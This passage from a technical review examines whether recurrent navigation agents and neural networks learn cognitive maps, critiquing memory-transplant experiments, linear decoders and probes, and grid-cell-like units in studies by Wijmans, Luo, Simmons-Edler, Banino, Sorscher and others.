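The memory therefore accounts for 13 of the 22 points between the two agents. The other 9 points appear even when the second agent starts with an empty memory. About 3 of them come from dropping the first agent's failures, which count as zero in its average. Without those failures, its SPL would be 62.9/0.951, or about 66%. Wijmans and colleagues don't explain the remaining 6 points. They describe the initial memory as the only difference between the two agents, but if that were so, an agent that starts with an empty memory should do no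 better than the first agent on the same episodes.

They also point out that 85.0% is about the same as the best sighted agents' score, and write that the blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision. But the blind pair had already been through each building once, while the sighted agents were seeing it for the first time.

The last two columns of the table show whether the second agent leaves out the first agent's detours. Each figure is the average distance from points on the first path to the nearest point on the second, minus the average distance from points on the second path to the nearest point on the first. In the square corridor, the first agent goes 3 m north to the shut door, returns, and walks 10 m by way of D. If the second agent goes straight to D, the 6 m detour lies 1.5 m from the second path on average, and the rest of the first path lies on the second. The first average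 is therefore 6 × 1.5/16 = 0.56 m. The second is zero because the first agent has been everywhere the second one goes. The difference of 0.56 m is close to the figures of 0.52 and 0.51 for the trained memory.

The researchers checked 216 episodes by hand and found that 62% contained at least one detour that looped back on itself. The average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m.

The transplant is strong evidence for the information claim. The information in the first agent's memory was good enough to shorten the second agent's trips through real floor plans, whereas a decoder may recover information too crude to act on. The transplant also establishes the use claim for the second agent, since replacing its memory improved its behaviour. The evidence about the first agent is less direct, because the second agent was trained at length to read the first agent's memory and may have learned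 to extract information that the first agent never uses. Wijmans and colleagues didn't send the first agent on a second trip with its own memory.

A useful further control would have been to start a second agent with the trained agent's memory of a different building. If the second agent then set off along a path that suited that other building, this would link its choices to the content of the memory. The researchers did use mismatched memories, but only as a baseline for some of their decoders.

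### A floor plan from 3,072 numbers

To test whether the memory contains a layout of the building, Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to predict a floor plan from the first agent's memory. The plan was a grid seen from above, with each cell marked as free floor or not. They limited the plan to places within 2.5 m of somewhere the agent had been, and tested the decoder on 5,000 episodes in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder.

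They scored these plans by their overlap with the true ones, or intersection over union (IoU). For free floor it is

IoU = cells that are free in both plans / cells that are free in at least one of them

Suppose a plan has 100 cells, of which 10 are free. The decoder marks 8 cells as free and is right about 6 of them. This means 10 + 8 - 6 = 12 cells are free in the true plan, the decoded plan or both, so the IoU is 6/12, or 50%. Plain accuracy would be 94%, because the decoder classified 94 of the 100 cells correctly. IoU is lower because it excludes the 88 cells correctly marked as blocked, many of which are easy to classify.

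The plans decoded from the trained agent's memory averaged an IoU of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network led along the same paths. Some of the trained agent's plans correctly showed places it had never visited. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor.

The agent's memory may not have contained that second wall. The decoder was trained on many houses and could have learned that a long straight path beside a wall usually means a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder relies on such regularities, and describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for predicting unseen places.

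The same reasoning applies to the rest of the plan. Every point on the agent's path is free space, and so is much of the area beside it. A decoder that could recover only the path could therefore draw a fair plan by widening it and adding walls where houses usually have them. The untrained control doesn't rule this out, because a network with random weights may have lost most of a long path by the time the agent reaches the goal. A better comparison would be a decoder given only the list of visited positions. If decoding from the memory produced better plans than decoding from this list, the memory would have to contain information about the building beyond the route.

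### Forgotten detours

To test how well the memory preserves the route, Wijmans and colleagues also trained decoders to recover the agent's position up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders given the memory from a different trip. Decoders could also predict where the agent would be 10 steps later. Predictions further ahead failed whenever the agent was going to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that knew a path was a dead end would have no reason to take it.

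The decoders made larger errors for positions on detours than for positions elsewhere on the path. Another decoder, which marked every place the agent had visited, was also less confident about the detour in an example the researchers show. They conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what matters for reaching the goal, and that this partly explains why the second agent takes shortcuts.

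Their measure may exaggerate the effect. It divides the error by the distance between the past and present positions, so an error of half a metre counts as 10% for a place 5 m away and as 50% for a place 1 m away. A detour that loops back tends to leave the agent close to where it has just been, so the same error counts for more. The second agent's direct paths don't depend on this measure, and they also suggest that the memory passes on little about detours.

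Forgetting detours makes sense for an agent that has one goal and never has to return, but it fits poorly with the claim that the agent builds a map. A dead end is useless on the way to T, but a navigator that later has to go somewhere else in the building needs a record of it. The memory might still record that one direction failed without recording the steps of the failed attempt, and decoders of past positions could detect only those steps.

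### A route with its loops removed

Most of these results would also follow if the memory held a simplified route, meaning a short list of positions along the first agent's path, with the loops cut out. In the square corridor, with A at (0, 0) and coordinates in metres east and north, the first agent's path was

(0, 0) → (0, 3) → (0, 0) → (5, 0) → (5, 5)

The path returns to (0, 0), so everything between the two visits can go. This leaves

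(0, 0) → (5, 0) → (5, 5)

A second agent with this list would walk 10 m instead of 16 and have a perfect SPL. The return trip needs only the same list in reverse order. The list contains positions, which are easier to reverse than a series of turns. The agent's inputs give its position and heading at every step, so it only has to head for the next point.

The simplified route can also account for some new paths. Suppose the first agent followed two walls of an empty room, 4 m north and then 3 m east. The second agent knows its own position and can subtract it from a later point on the list, much as a mouse can with two stored vectors. If it skips the corner and walks 5 m diagonally, it crosses floor that the first agent never touched.

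Wijmans and colleagues measured how far the second agent strays in this way, using the episodes in which the first agent was less efficient than average and so left the most room for improvement. The second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the first agent's path on the outward trip and 0.55 m on the return. The researchers infer that the memory includes expectations about which unexplored floor is free.

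These distances are short, given that one step forward is 0.25 m. The diagonal across the 3 m by 4 m corner lies 0.86 m on average from the path along the two walls. An agent that cut such corners on a little over a third of its outward trip, and otherwise stayed on the old path, would produce the figure of 0.32 m. To match the figure for the return trip, it would have to cut corners for nearly two-thirds of the way. Neither the simplified route nor a map explains this difference. Wijmans and colleagues also give no corresponding distances for second agents with an empty or untrained memory, which must have strayed from the first agent's path too because they didn't know it.

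A simplified route could not explain everything the second agent might have done, because a list of visited points has no information about obstacles away from the path. The second agent would need more than this list if it regularly crossed wide stretches of unvisited floor without hitting the furniture, or went through a doorway that the first agent had never used. Its weights could supply some of the missing information, since an agent trained in hundreds of houses can learn that the middle of a room is often clear, but they can't supply the position of a particular table. The average distance doesn't show whether the second agent ever did such things, because many small cut corners and a few long departures can give the same average.

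A simplified route and a map would lead to different behaviour on trips to a third place, but Wijmans and colleagues tested only trips between the old start and the old goal. In the square corridor, a second agent could be sent from A to B, which the first agent never reached because the door was shut. The simplified route would leave out the detour to the door, which the first agent seems to forget, so the second agent would probably head north, find the way blocked after 3 m, turn back, and go round by D and C, a total of 21 m. With a map that included the door, it would have reason to go round at once, which takes 15 m.

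In Tolman's terms, a strip map that works in both directions is enough to explain the results so far. A comprehensive map could also produce them, but the tasks did not require anything that a comprehensive map adds.

### Taking away the position readings

The agent also never has to find out where it is. O'Keefe and Nadel's definition of a cognitive map requires an agent to do this, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results don't fully meet that definition. Because the agent receives its position and heading at every step, any two places it remembers already share one set of coordinates, and its memory only has to add what lies between them.

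One experiment removed this help by setting the second agent's position and heading readings to zero throughout the trip, so the agent had to rely on the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. In principle, it can do path integration from its actions alone because the simulated movements are exact. But it must also cope with collisions, which it can no longer detect from its position readings. The second agent needed extra training signals for this task, including a reward for turning towards the shortest path.

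The second agent often completed trips of up to 5 m but did worse on longer ones. The return trip was easier because it starts at the goal, with the second agent facing the way the first was heading when it arrived. Turning round and walking forward therefore brings the second agent closer to the first agent's starting point. On the outward trip, the first agent's final heading doesn't indicate the right direction.

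This result adds to the evidence that the memory contains usable spatial information, and it shows that the second agent isn't helpless without a perfect position sensor. But it demonstrates only path integration over short distances, helped by a memory of the earlier trip. The researchers report no result for an empty memory under the same conditions, so we don't know how much the memory helped. The agent also didn't use its surroundings to work out where it was after losing track of its position, which an animal with a map should be able to do. A blind agent would find this hard whatever it had stored, because it can learn about its surroundings only by bumping into them.

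### Agents that can see

The near-perfect agents that raised the question of learned maps in the first place have cameras. Wijmans and colleagues could not repeat the transplant with them, because a sighted agent's first path is already so close to the shortest that a second agent has almost nothing to improve. They did train the floor-plan decoder on the memory of a DD-PPO agent with a depth camera. The results conflict:

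| Memory of | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained sighted agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

The untrained network scored higher on IoU, but the trained agent scored higher on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of free cells and the share of blocked cells that the decoder gets right.

A decoder with no information about the layout could get scores close to those in the second row. Suppose 43 of 100 cells are free and the decoder marks every cell as free. Its IoU is 43/100, or 43%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% on the free cells and 0% on the others, or 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers don't report how much of the floor was free, so this is only a possible explanation for the untrained network's high IoU. If it is right, the trained agent's memory contains some information about the layout, but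 not much that this decoder could extract.

Wijmans and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive. They note that a sighted agent might store something sparser than a floor plan, such as a graph of places, and fill in the details by looking. They also suspect that learning produces maps only when a task has no easier solution, and vision offers one. The blind agent's memory is therefore weak evidence about what sighted agents store, even though both use an LSTM and learn the same task.

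Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with a Mole*, give a more detailed reason why sight might discourage mapping. An agent about to hit an obstacle can avoid it by reacting to the current image or by using its memory of the obstacle. Reacting is easier to learn, because the memory would have to preserve the information over many steps, and the training signal weakens as it passes back through them. They used this argument to design a training method in which a blind agent helps a sighted one build a better memory.

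The sighted agent updates its memory as it moves through a simulated building. Every 3 m, blind helpers receive a copy of this memory, and each has to reach a different point 3 to 5 m away. Bono and colleagues discard points that a helper could reach by heading almost straight for them. The helpers learn to imitate the shortest path, and correcting their mistakes also adjusts the network that wrote the memory. The helpers are used only during training.

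Unlike the first agent in the transplant experiment, the sighted agent learns to leave a useful memory for others. Its helpers also have to reach places that it wasn't heading for, which the transplant experiment didn't include. The method therefore gives evidence about what a recurrent memory can learn to hold when training requires it, but not about whether such a memory arises from navigation alone.

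The helpers, combined with ordinary imitation learning, raised the sighted agent's success rate in simulation to 95.5%, from 89.6% for an agent trained only by reinforcement learning. On a real robot in an office building, it completed 9 of 11 trips, compared with 5 for the agent trained only by reinforcement learning. But an agent that imitated the same short trips without blind helpers reached 94.2% in simulation and completed 8 of the 11 real trips, so much of the gain may come from the additional trips. The results with simulated sensor and motor noise are hard to interpret because the reported figures conflict. The agent that reached 95.5% without noise has a success rate of 90.9% in the main comparison but 80.7% in a breakdown of the method's variants, where the 90.9% belongs to another variant.

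Bono and colleagues also decoded floor plans from the memories but, unlike Wijmans and colleagues, then planned routes on them. For each plan, they picked ten points that were reachable in the real building and checked whether the plan contained a route to them. The agent trained only by reinforcement learning had more accurate plans than the agent trained with helpers, with an IoU of 31.0% compared with 19.8%, but its plans contained a route only 37.9% of the time, compared with 66.5%. A few wrong cells across a doorway hardly change the overlap, but they block the only way through. The blind agent's 32.5% therefore gives little idea of whether anyone could find a route on the plan decoded from its memory.

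## Reading location out of an agent's memory

A decoder produced the floor plans of the blind agent's buildings, and much of the evidence that recurrent agents store locations comes from decoders. Decoders are easy to train and can be very accurate, but their accuracy can have several explanations, some of which involve very little memory and no map.

### How a decoder works

To build a decoder, a researcher lets a trained agent move around and records its hidden state h and its true position p at every step. The simplest kind predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state:

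p̂ = A h + b

For a hidden state of 512 numbers and a position with two coordinates, A contains 1,024 weights and b contains two constants. Fitting the decoder means finding the values that minimise the squared distance between p̂ and p over the recorded steps. This usually includes a penalty for large weights, a combination called ridge regression, which makes the decoder less likely to fit noise in the data. The agent's own weights stay fixed, so the decoder adds nothing to its memory.

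The researcher then tests the decoder on hidden states that were not in its training data and compares its error with that of a guess that ignores the hidden state, such as the centre of the room. An agent's hidden state often changes little from one step to the next, so if the researcher sets aside single steps at random, nearly every test state will have a close neighbour in the training data. Setting aside whole stretches of an episode is a stricter test, and setting aside whole buildings is stricter still.

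A low decoding error on new data means that the hidden state varies consistently with position. This supports the claim that the hidden state contains information about position, but not the claim that the agent uses it. It also doesn't show where the information came from. The blind agent, for example, receives its current position as an input, so decoding that position would reveal almost nothing about what the agent has learned.

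### A memory that only adds up moves

Suppose an agent's hidden state consists of three numbers, all zero at the start. Each metre east adds (1, 1, 2) to them, each metre north adds (1, -1, 0), and moves west and south subtract the same amounts. At a point x metres east and y metres north of the start, the hidden state is

h = (x + y, x - y, 2x)

A linear decoder can recover the position exactly, since x = (h1 + h2)/2 and y = (h1 - h2)/2. It works in every building and after any number of steps.

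In the square corridor, the agent does only path integration. It reaches C from A with the same hidden state, (10, 0, 10), whether it goes by way of B, goes by way of D, or first runs into the shut door, turns back and walks 16 m in all. No decoder could recover from that state which way the agent came, whether the door was shut, or where B and D are.

A decoder can nevertheless appear to find walls in such a memory. If an agent starts in the south-west corner of a square room with 4 m sides and is now x metres east and y metres north of that corner, its distance to the nearest wall is the smallest of x, 4 - x, y and 4 - y. A flexible decoder trained in this room could learn that formula and give the right distance everywhere in the room. In a room with 8 m sides, the same decoder would give a distance of zero for an agent in the middle, 4 m from every wall, because it reads only the agent's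 position from the memory and the information about the first room's walls is in its own weights.

### Location from networks that never navigate

A decoder can find location even in a network that has no memory. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, studied networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory room and marked out a grid of 17 × 17 positions in a small square area. At each of the 289 positions they took 24 views, 15° apart, for a total of 6,936 pictures. They fed each picture separately into one of three standard vision networks, which either had been trained on photographs or had random weights. Linear decoders then used the network's activity to predict the camera's coordinates, heading and distance to the nearest wall.

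Decoders trained on 30% of the positions did far better on the remaining positions than guesses that ignored the picture. This was true of all three networks, trained or untrained.

This is probably because pictures taken a short distance apart in the same direction look much alike, and even a network with random weights tends to respond similarly to similar pictures. The decoder then only has to interpolate between positions it was trained on. If the training data include a random 30% of positions, a position away from the edges has a 94% chance of having at least one of its eight neighbours in the training data.

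Luo and colleagues also tested the units in these networks against neuroscientists' criteria for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells, which are much more active near a wall than in the middle of a room. Many units met the criteria, even in networks with random weights, and most responded to a mixture of these features. When the researchers removed the units with the strongest spatial responses and retrained the decoders, the error barely rose, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights raised the error more, but some decoding was still possible after a large share of the units had been removed. They concluded that "spatial" cells may be an inevitable by-product of complex networks and unnecessary for spatial cognition, and that the search for such cell types should be abandoned.

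*eLife* published three reviews with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, and its editors judged the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. One reviewer was largely persuaded but asked about grid cells, which the analysis leaves out. Another pointed out that the walls in this one room have distinctive patterns, which might reveal the camera's position in a way that wouldn't generalise. This reviewer also noted that spatial cells in rodents persist in the dark, whereas units that depend on an image should not.

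The third reviewer compared the units with recordings from animals and found the resemblance weak. The networks' border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, while many border cells in the brain respond whichever way the animal faces. The reviewer was also not surprised that a decoder can find position in many weakly tuned units. To show that the spatial units are superfluous, Luo and colleagues would have to disable them in a network that navigates and test whether it still can.

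In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said they meant their networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. They said anyone who claims a special role for a type of cell should first rule out this hypothesis. They defended linear decoding as standard practice and planned further tests with blurred pictures and altered rooms.

The third reviewer is right about the removal experiment. Because Luo and colleagues retrained the decoder each time, the result shows that the remaining units carry the same information, but not which units a navigating network would rely on. The decoding result is harder to dismiss, and it matters for recurrent agents with cameras because the current picture reveals the agent's position in a familiar room. A decoder could therefore find position in the hidden state even if the agent remembered nothing. To test memory, a researcher could blank the camera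 for a while and check whether the decoder still works, or try to decode places the agent has already left.

### Past and future positions in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded the past and future positions of foraging agents from their memory, a GRU with 512 units. The environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 × 96 cells with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it. It has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy high enough. Eating temporarily depletes the cows in a patch, so the agent has to leave and come back later.

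The trained agents began each episode by walking in widening loops around their starting point, and later returned to food patches by direct routes. Agents without memory often got stuck in small loops and died sooner. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 patch choices by five agents. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. This suggests that they remember something about individual patches. However, recency had the largest effect, and the model has no term for distance. A recently visited patch is often close by, so part of this preference may be for nearby food.

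Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The decoders estimated the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance for times up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so this range is at most roughly the time between two meals. The researchers interpret these results as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

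The agent's present position might be enough to explain them. As the chance level, the researchers used the average distance that an agent moves in the same interval, which is roughly the error of guessing that it stays where it is. Because the agent lives in a bounded arena and often returns to the middle, a better guess is a point somewhat closer to the centre. Let σ be the spread of the agent's positions around the centre along one axis, and ρ the correlation between its position now and its position k steps earlier or later. If both errors are root mean squares, they are

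error of guessing the present position = σ √(2(1 - ρ))

error of guessing ρ times the present position = σ √(1 - ρ²)

With σ = 20 cells and ρ = 0.5, the errors are 20 and 17.3 cells. A memory that only adds up moves could therefore beat this baseline for both past and future positions, without storing a record of the past or a plan for the future. Comparing the decoder with one that receives only the agent's present position would make the test more convincing.

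How these agents were trained matters even more. Besides earning reward, the network had to output the agent's position relative to the start, and training penalised errors in this output. A small additional layer computed the output from the same hidden state that the decoders later used, so training pushed the hidden state towards containing a decodable position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this training signal, decoding fell to chance. The signal used positions relative to the start, which may explain why decoders for positions relative to the agent's own body never did better than chance.

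The researchers conclude that agents trained on reward alone failed to encode their position. This negative result is useful, but it fits poorly with their broader claim that such representations emerge in agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents without the extra training signal did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns changed little. Perhaps a stored position helps an agent cover long distances, but the extra signal might also have improved what the network learned in other ways. Removing the signal does not distinguish between these explanations.

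The researchers trained the decoders in this study to recover only the agent's own track. They could not log the exact locations of trees, rocks and lakes, which limited what they could learn about landmarks. The agents' direct returns to food are better evidence that they stored something about other places. A decoder for the direction of an out-of-view food patch, tested in new arenas, would provide more direct evidence.

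### The decoder's dictum

The philosophical objections to using decoders to study brains also apply to using them on artificial agents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that what they call the decoder's dictum is false. According to this dictum, if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it.

Its defenders usually reason from the simplicity of linear decoders. A single neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next stage of the brain could extract whatever a linear decoder can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, decoders can tell from a brain scan of the primary visual cortex which way a striped pattern is tilted.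 The scan is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that respond to particular angles, and researchers still disagree about which feature of the signal makes the decoding possible.

Higher accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In one scanning study, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from an area specialised for motion. Failure to decode information also isn't good evidence that it is absent. Decoders applied to scans of a monkey's face-processing areas could not recover which face the animal was looking at, although recordings from the same region showed that single neurons strongly represent it. Despite the chance-level result, the ForageWorld agents might likewise store their position in a form that a linear decoder can't read.

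Ritchie and colleagues think decoding becomes better evidence when it helps to predict behaviour. They consider a simple correlation insufficient, because a brain area may carry information that merely accompanies the information in use. They want the structure of the activity to predict behaviour in detail, through a plausible psychological model. In some experiments, for instance, people were slower to categorise objects that evoked brain activity close to the boundary between a decoder's two categories. A comparable test for a navigation agent would be whether errors in its decoded position predict the direction and size of its steering errors.

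Because an artificial agent's policy weights are known, researchers can also check whether the combination of numbers that the decoder reads affects the choice of action, which is rarely possible with brains. A combination with no immediate effect may still influence later actions, because the recurrent weights can carry it forward.

### Checks on the decoder

The results with random vision networks show why an untrained control is needed, but this control doesn't reveal how much the decoder itself has learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that accuracy alone can't distinguish information in a network from what the decoder has learned to predict.

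Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a decoder's accuracy comes from the decoder itself. Their decoders predicted grammatical properties of words, such as part of speech, from a language model's activity. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a decoder has to memorise the labels. A decoder's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, they found that linear decoders were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy, which is a reason to limit a decoder's power.

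Control tasks can mislead as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such baselines but objects that the best model for a control task simply memorises, so the task has little in common with real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a decoder that was about 94% accurate on parts of speech and 74% accurate on the random labels. By this measure it was the least selective decoder in the comparison, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. One explanation is that a network's activity identifies the word, which determines the label, so the activity helps with the control task.

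A navigation version could give each cell of the floor random coordinates in place of its true ones. But one cell's random coordinates give no clue to the next cell's, so no decoder could predict them for cells outside its training data. Testing on new positions, as Luo and colleagues did, therefore already rules out pure memorising, but it doesn't rule out a decoder that has learned the layout of the room, like the one in the example with 4 m walls. Only a test in new rooms can do that, and the new rooms should differ from the old ones in ways that matter. In ForageWorld, a single decoder worked across many arenas, but all of them had the same size and orientation, and the agent always started in the centre.

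### "Cognitive maps" in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies decoding to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, and calls the results cognitive maps. The model's prompt contains a complete plan of a square grid, 7 to 15 cells on a side, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the agent. At each step, the model reasons in text, then chooses one of four moves. The task doesn't require the model to explore or remember where it has been.

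The decoder receives the model's activity at the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and classifies that cell as wall, open, agent, goal or padding (which fills out the smaller grids). Repeating this for every cell produces a map. A two-layer decoder was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear one. The maps usually marked the true cells of the agent and the goal, but they also gave those labels to several nearby cells and showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for the agent or the goal was on average less than two cells from the true position.

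The paper infers from the gap between the two decoders that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But this design would handicap a linear decoder even if the model stored the agent's coordinates as two plain numbers. To decide whether the agent is in a given cell, the decoder has to compare the cell's coordinates with the agent's, and a weighted sum can't do that. As the given cell moves across the grid, the sum can only rise or fall steadily, whereas the right answer is "yes" at one cell and "no" on every side of it. A linear decoder that predicted the agent's coordinates directly would be a fairer test.

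The researchers also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps, the kind of link to behaviour that Ritchie and colleagues recommend. On average, 83% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map, and the researchers attribute many of the model's errors to an inaccurate internal representation of the grid.

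This comparison is weaker than it looks because two of the four moves are often optimal, so a mistake on the true grid has a fair chance of being correct on some other map. The reverse figure is also higher for most grid sizes. Of the moves that were mistakes on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were optimal on the true grid, depending on grid size. Overall, about 87% of moves were optimal on the true grid. The model's behaviour therefore follows the prompt more closely than it follows the decoded map.

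After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The paper suggests that the model had reorganised its activity around the next action. In support of this, the accuracy of another decoder, which predicted the next move, rose from 42% before the reasoning to 66% after it.

The researchers then tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time did not change the move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing all the layers at once did change it, but according to the main text only at the symbols of the grid or just before the answer. The first of these amounts to showing the model a different grid. Replacing all the layers at the end of the prompt, where the maps had been easiest to decode, had no effect. The study therefore supports the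 information claim for this model but provides no evidence that its moves depend on the decoded map.

The researchers had also planned a version in which the model was shown only the cells it had seen so far. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Only this version would have required the model to build a layout from its own travels, but the researchers left it for future work.

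## Networks whose units resemble place cells and grid cells

A decoder can recover location by combining hundreds of units, even if no single unit represents it. Some researchers instead examine units one at a time, looking for any that respond to location as place cells and grid cells do. Many neuroscientists identify those cells with the cognitive map, so a network that developed similar units by itself would come closer to O'Keefe and Nadel's definition than one from which location can only be decoded. Several networks contain such units, but researchers disagree about whether they arose from the task or from the designers' choices.

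### A path integrator with grid-like units

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known of these networks in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. In its first form, the network tracks a simulated rat instead of navigating. The rat wanders around a square arena with 2.2 m sides, and an LSTM receives its speed and rate of turning at each step. The LSTM's output passes through a layer of 512 units to the output units.

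During training, the network had to reproduce at every step the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which encoded the rat's true location and heading. The place cells were scattered at random over the arena, each most active at its own centre and less active further away, and the head-direction cells had various preferred directions. The network's output units resemble these cells because training required it, but the 512 intermediate units had no such target. After 15 seconds of wandering, the network's average location error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

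Banino and colleagues then mapped each of the 512 units' average activity across the arena. They gave each unit a grid score, which is high if the pattern matches itself when rotated by 60°, as a triangular lattice does. They set the threshold so that about 5% of maps with shuffled patches of activity would pass, equivalent to about 26 units. Of the actual units, 129 (25.2%) passed. The spacing of these grids clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, with a ratio between neighbouring clusters similar to that in rodents. Another 10.2% of the units resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% resembled border cells. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, 23% of the units were grid-like on average. The grid units did not emerge without dropout, a training technique that here silenced a random half of the 512 units at each step, although DeepMind, where most of the researchers worked, announced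 that they had "spontaneously emerged".

### An agent that steers by a grid code

Grid cells could help with navigation because a navigator can find the distance to a goal by subtracting the grid code for its current position from the code for the goal. Suppose a navigator on a straight road has one code that repeats every 3 m and another that repeats every 4 m. At 7 m the codes are 1 and 3, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. At a goal 10 m along the road they are 1 and 2. The differences are 0 and 3, because going forward from 3 to 2 on a scale that repeats every 4 is a step of 3. The only distance under 12 m with those remainders is 3 m, so the goal is 3 m ahead.

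To test this idea, Banino and colleagues built the path integrator into an agent with a camera. A vision network corrected the path integrator on about 5% of steps. A second LSTM, the policy, received the grid layer's activity and chose the actions. The researchers also gave the agent a dedicated memory for the goal. Whenever the agent reached it, the system saved the grid layer's activity and fed this "goal code" to the policy from then on. Only the policy learned from reward. The path integrator and the vision network still learned from the true activity of the artificial cells.

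The agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal, then restarted elsewhere. The table gives the average scores per episode that Banino and colleagues report. The place-cell agent received true place-cell activity from the simulator instead of a grid code, and the baseline agent received neither.

| Environment | Grid-code agent | Place-cell agent | Baseline agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
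| Square arena | 289 | 238 | | |
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Rooms with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger version, no retraining | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | |

The place-cell agent had perfect information about its location and still scored lower than the grid-cell agent, so the way location is encoded seems to matter. This doesn't show that the grid-like units matter, because they made up only about a fifth of the grid-cell agent's grid layer.

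Two experiments changed the goal code. In the first, the researchers replaced it with a code recorded at another point in the arena. The agent went straight to that point and circled it, although there was no goal there. Its behaviour changed to fit the new code, which is good evidence that the agent uses the code. But the experiment replaced the whole code, so the result would have been the same if the code had consisted of two plain coordinates.

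The second experiment targeted the grid-like units. When the researchers silenced the quarter of the goal code with the highest grid scores, the agent averaged 126.1 points, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter, a difference of fewer than three arrivals per episode. Banino and colleagues attribute the small effect to training, when the agent learned to cope with a random fifth of the goal code being silent. Part of the difference could also come from lost information about direction. The random selection spared units strongly tuned to head direction, but the researchers mention no such protection when they silenced the grid-like units, some of which may also have been tuned to direction.

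The grid-code agent also took shortcuts. In a maze modelled on Tolman's sunburst, five parallel corridors led towards the goal, and only the last was open until the agent reached the goal once. When all five opened, it preferred the most direct ones and scored about twice as high as the other two agents. In another maze, the shortest corridors had been closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent had never seen inside them. When they opened, the grid-code agent used them, while the other agents kept to the longer route.

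These shortcuts resemble those of the mouse with two stored vectors, because the policy receives the agent's present location and the goal's in the same format. The agent doesn't need a layout of the maze to take them. It only has to compare the two locations and find a way past the walls, and its training had included doors that opened and closed at random.

### Where the lattices come from

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported similar units in the same year. Its network was simpler and was trained to output x and y coordinates, with noise and a penalty on high activity. The grids were mostly square.

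Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation for these lattices in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They trained three kinds of network to produce place-cell activity, including one that receives place-cell activity as its input and does no path integration. All three gave the same results. With broad place cells as the target, the units formed square grids. When each place cell also had an inhibitory surround, a ring where its activity falls below the resting level, the units formed irregular patches. When the units were also constrained to have no negative activity, they formed regular triangular lattices.

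Sorscher and colleagues also criticised Banino's network. They found that its units' grid scores were no higher than those of maps of smoothed random noise, a harder comparison than shuffled patches. When they removed a wall and the simulated rat walked out of the training arena, the units' activity usually froze. Their own network could track the rat outside the arena if training had kept its connection weights small.

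The mathematics of the target explains why the surround matters. A place cell with a surround is a narrow bump minus a wider one. At distance d from the cell's centre, its activity is

target(d) = a exp(-d²/2σ²) - b exp(-d²/2s²σ²)

where a and b are the heights of the two bumps, σ is the width of the narrow one, and s is how many times wider the other one is. Any such pattern is a sum of waves. On a flat floor, waves with frequency k have a strength proportional to

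a exp(-σ²k²/2) - b s² exp(-s²σ²k²/2)

Without a surround, b is zero and the strength is greatest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity with no preferred spacing. With s = 2 and a = 4b, the two terms cancel at k = 0 and the strength peaks at k = 0.96/σ. This corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5σ, or 78 cm if σ is 12 cm. According to the theory, the network's units reproduce the strongest waves in the target. Three of these waves at 60° to one another add up to a triangular lattice, and the requirement that activity not be negative favours this combination. The target's designer therefore sets the approximate spacing of the grids by choosing σ, even though the target contains no lattice.

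### Eleven thousand networks

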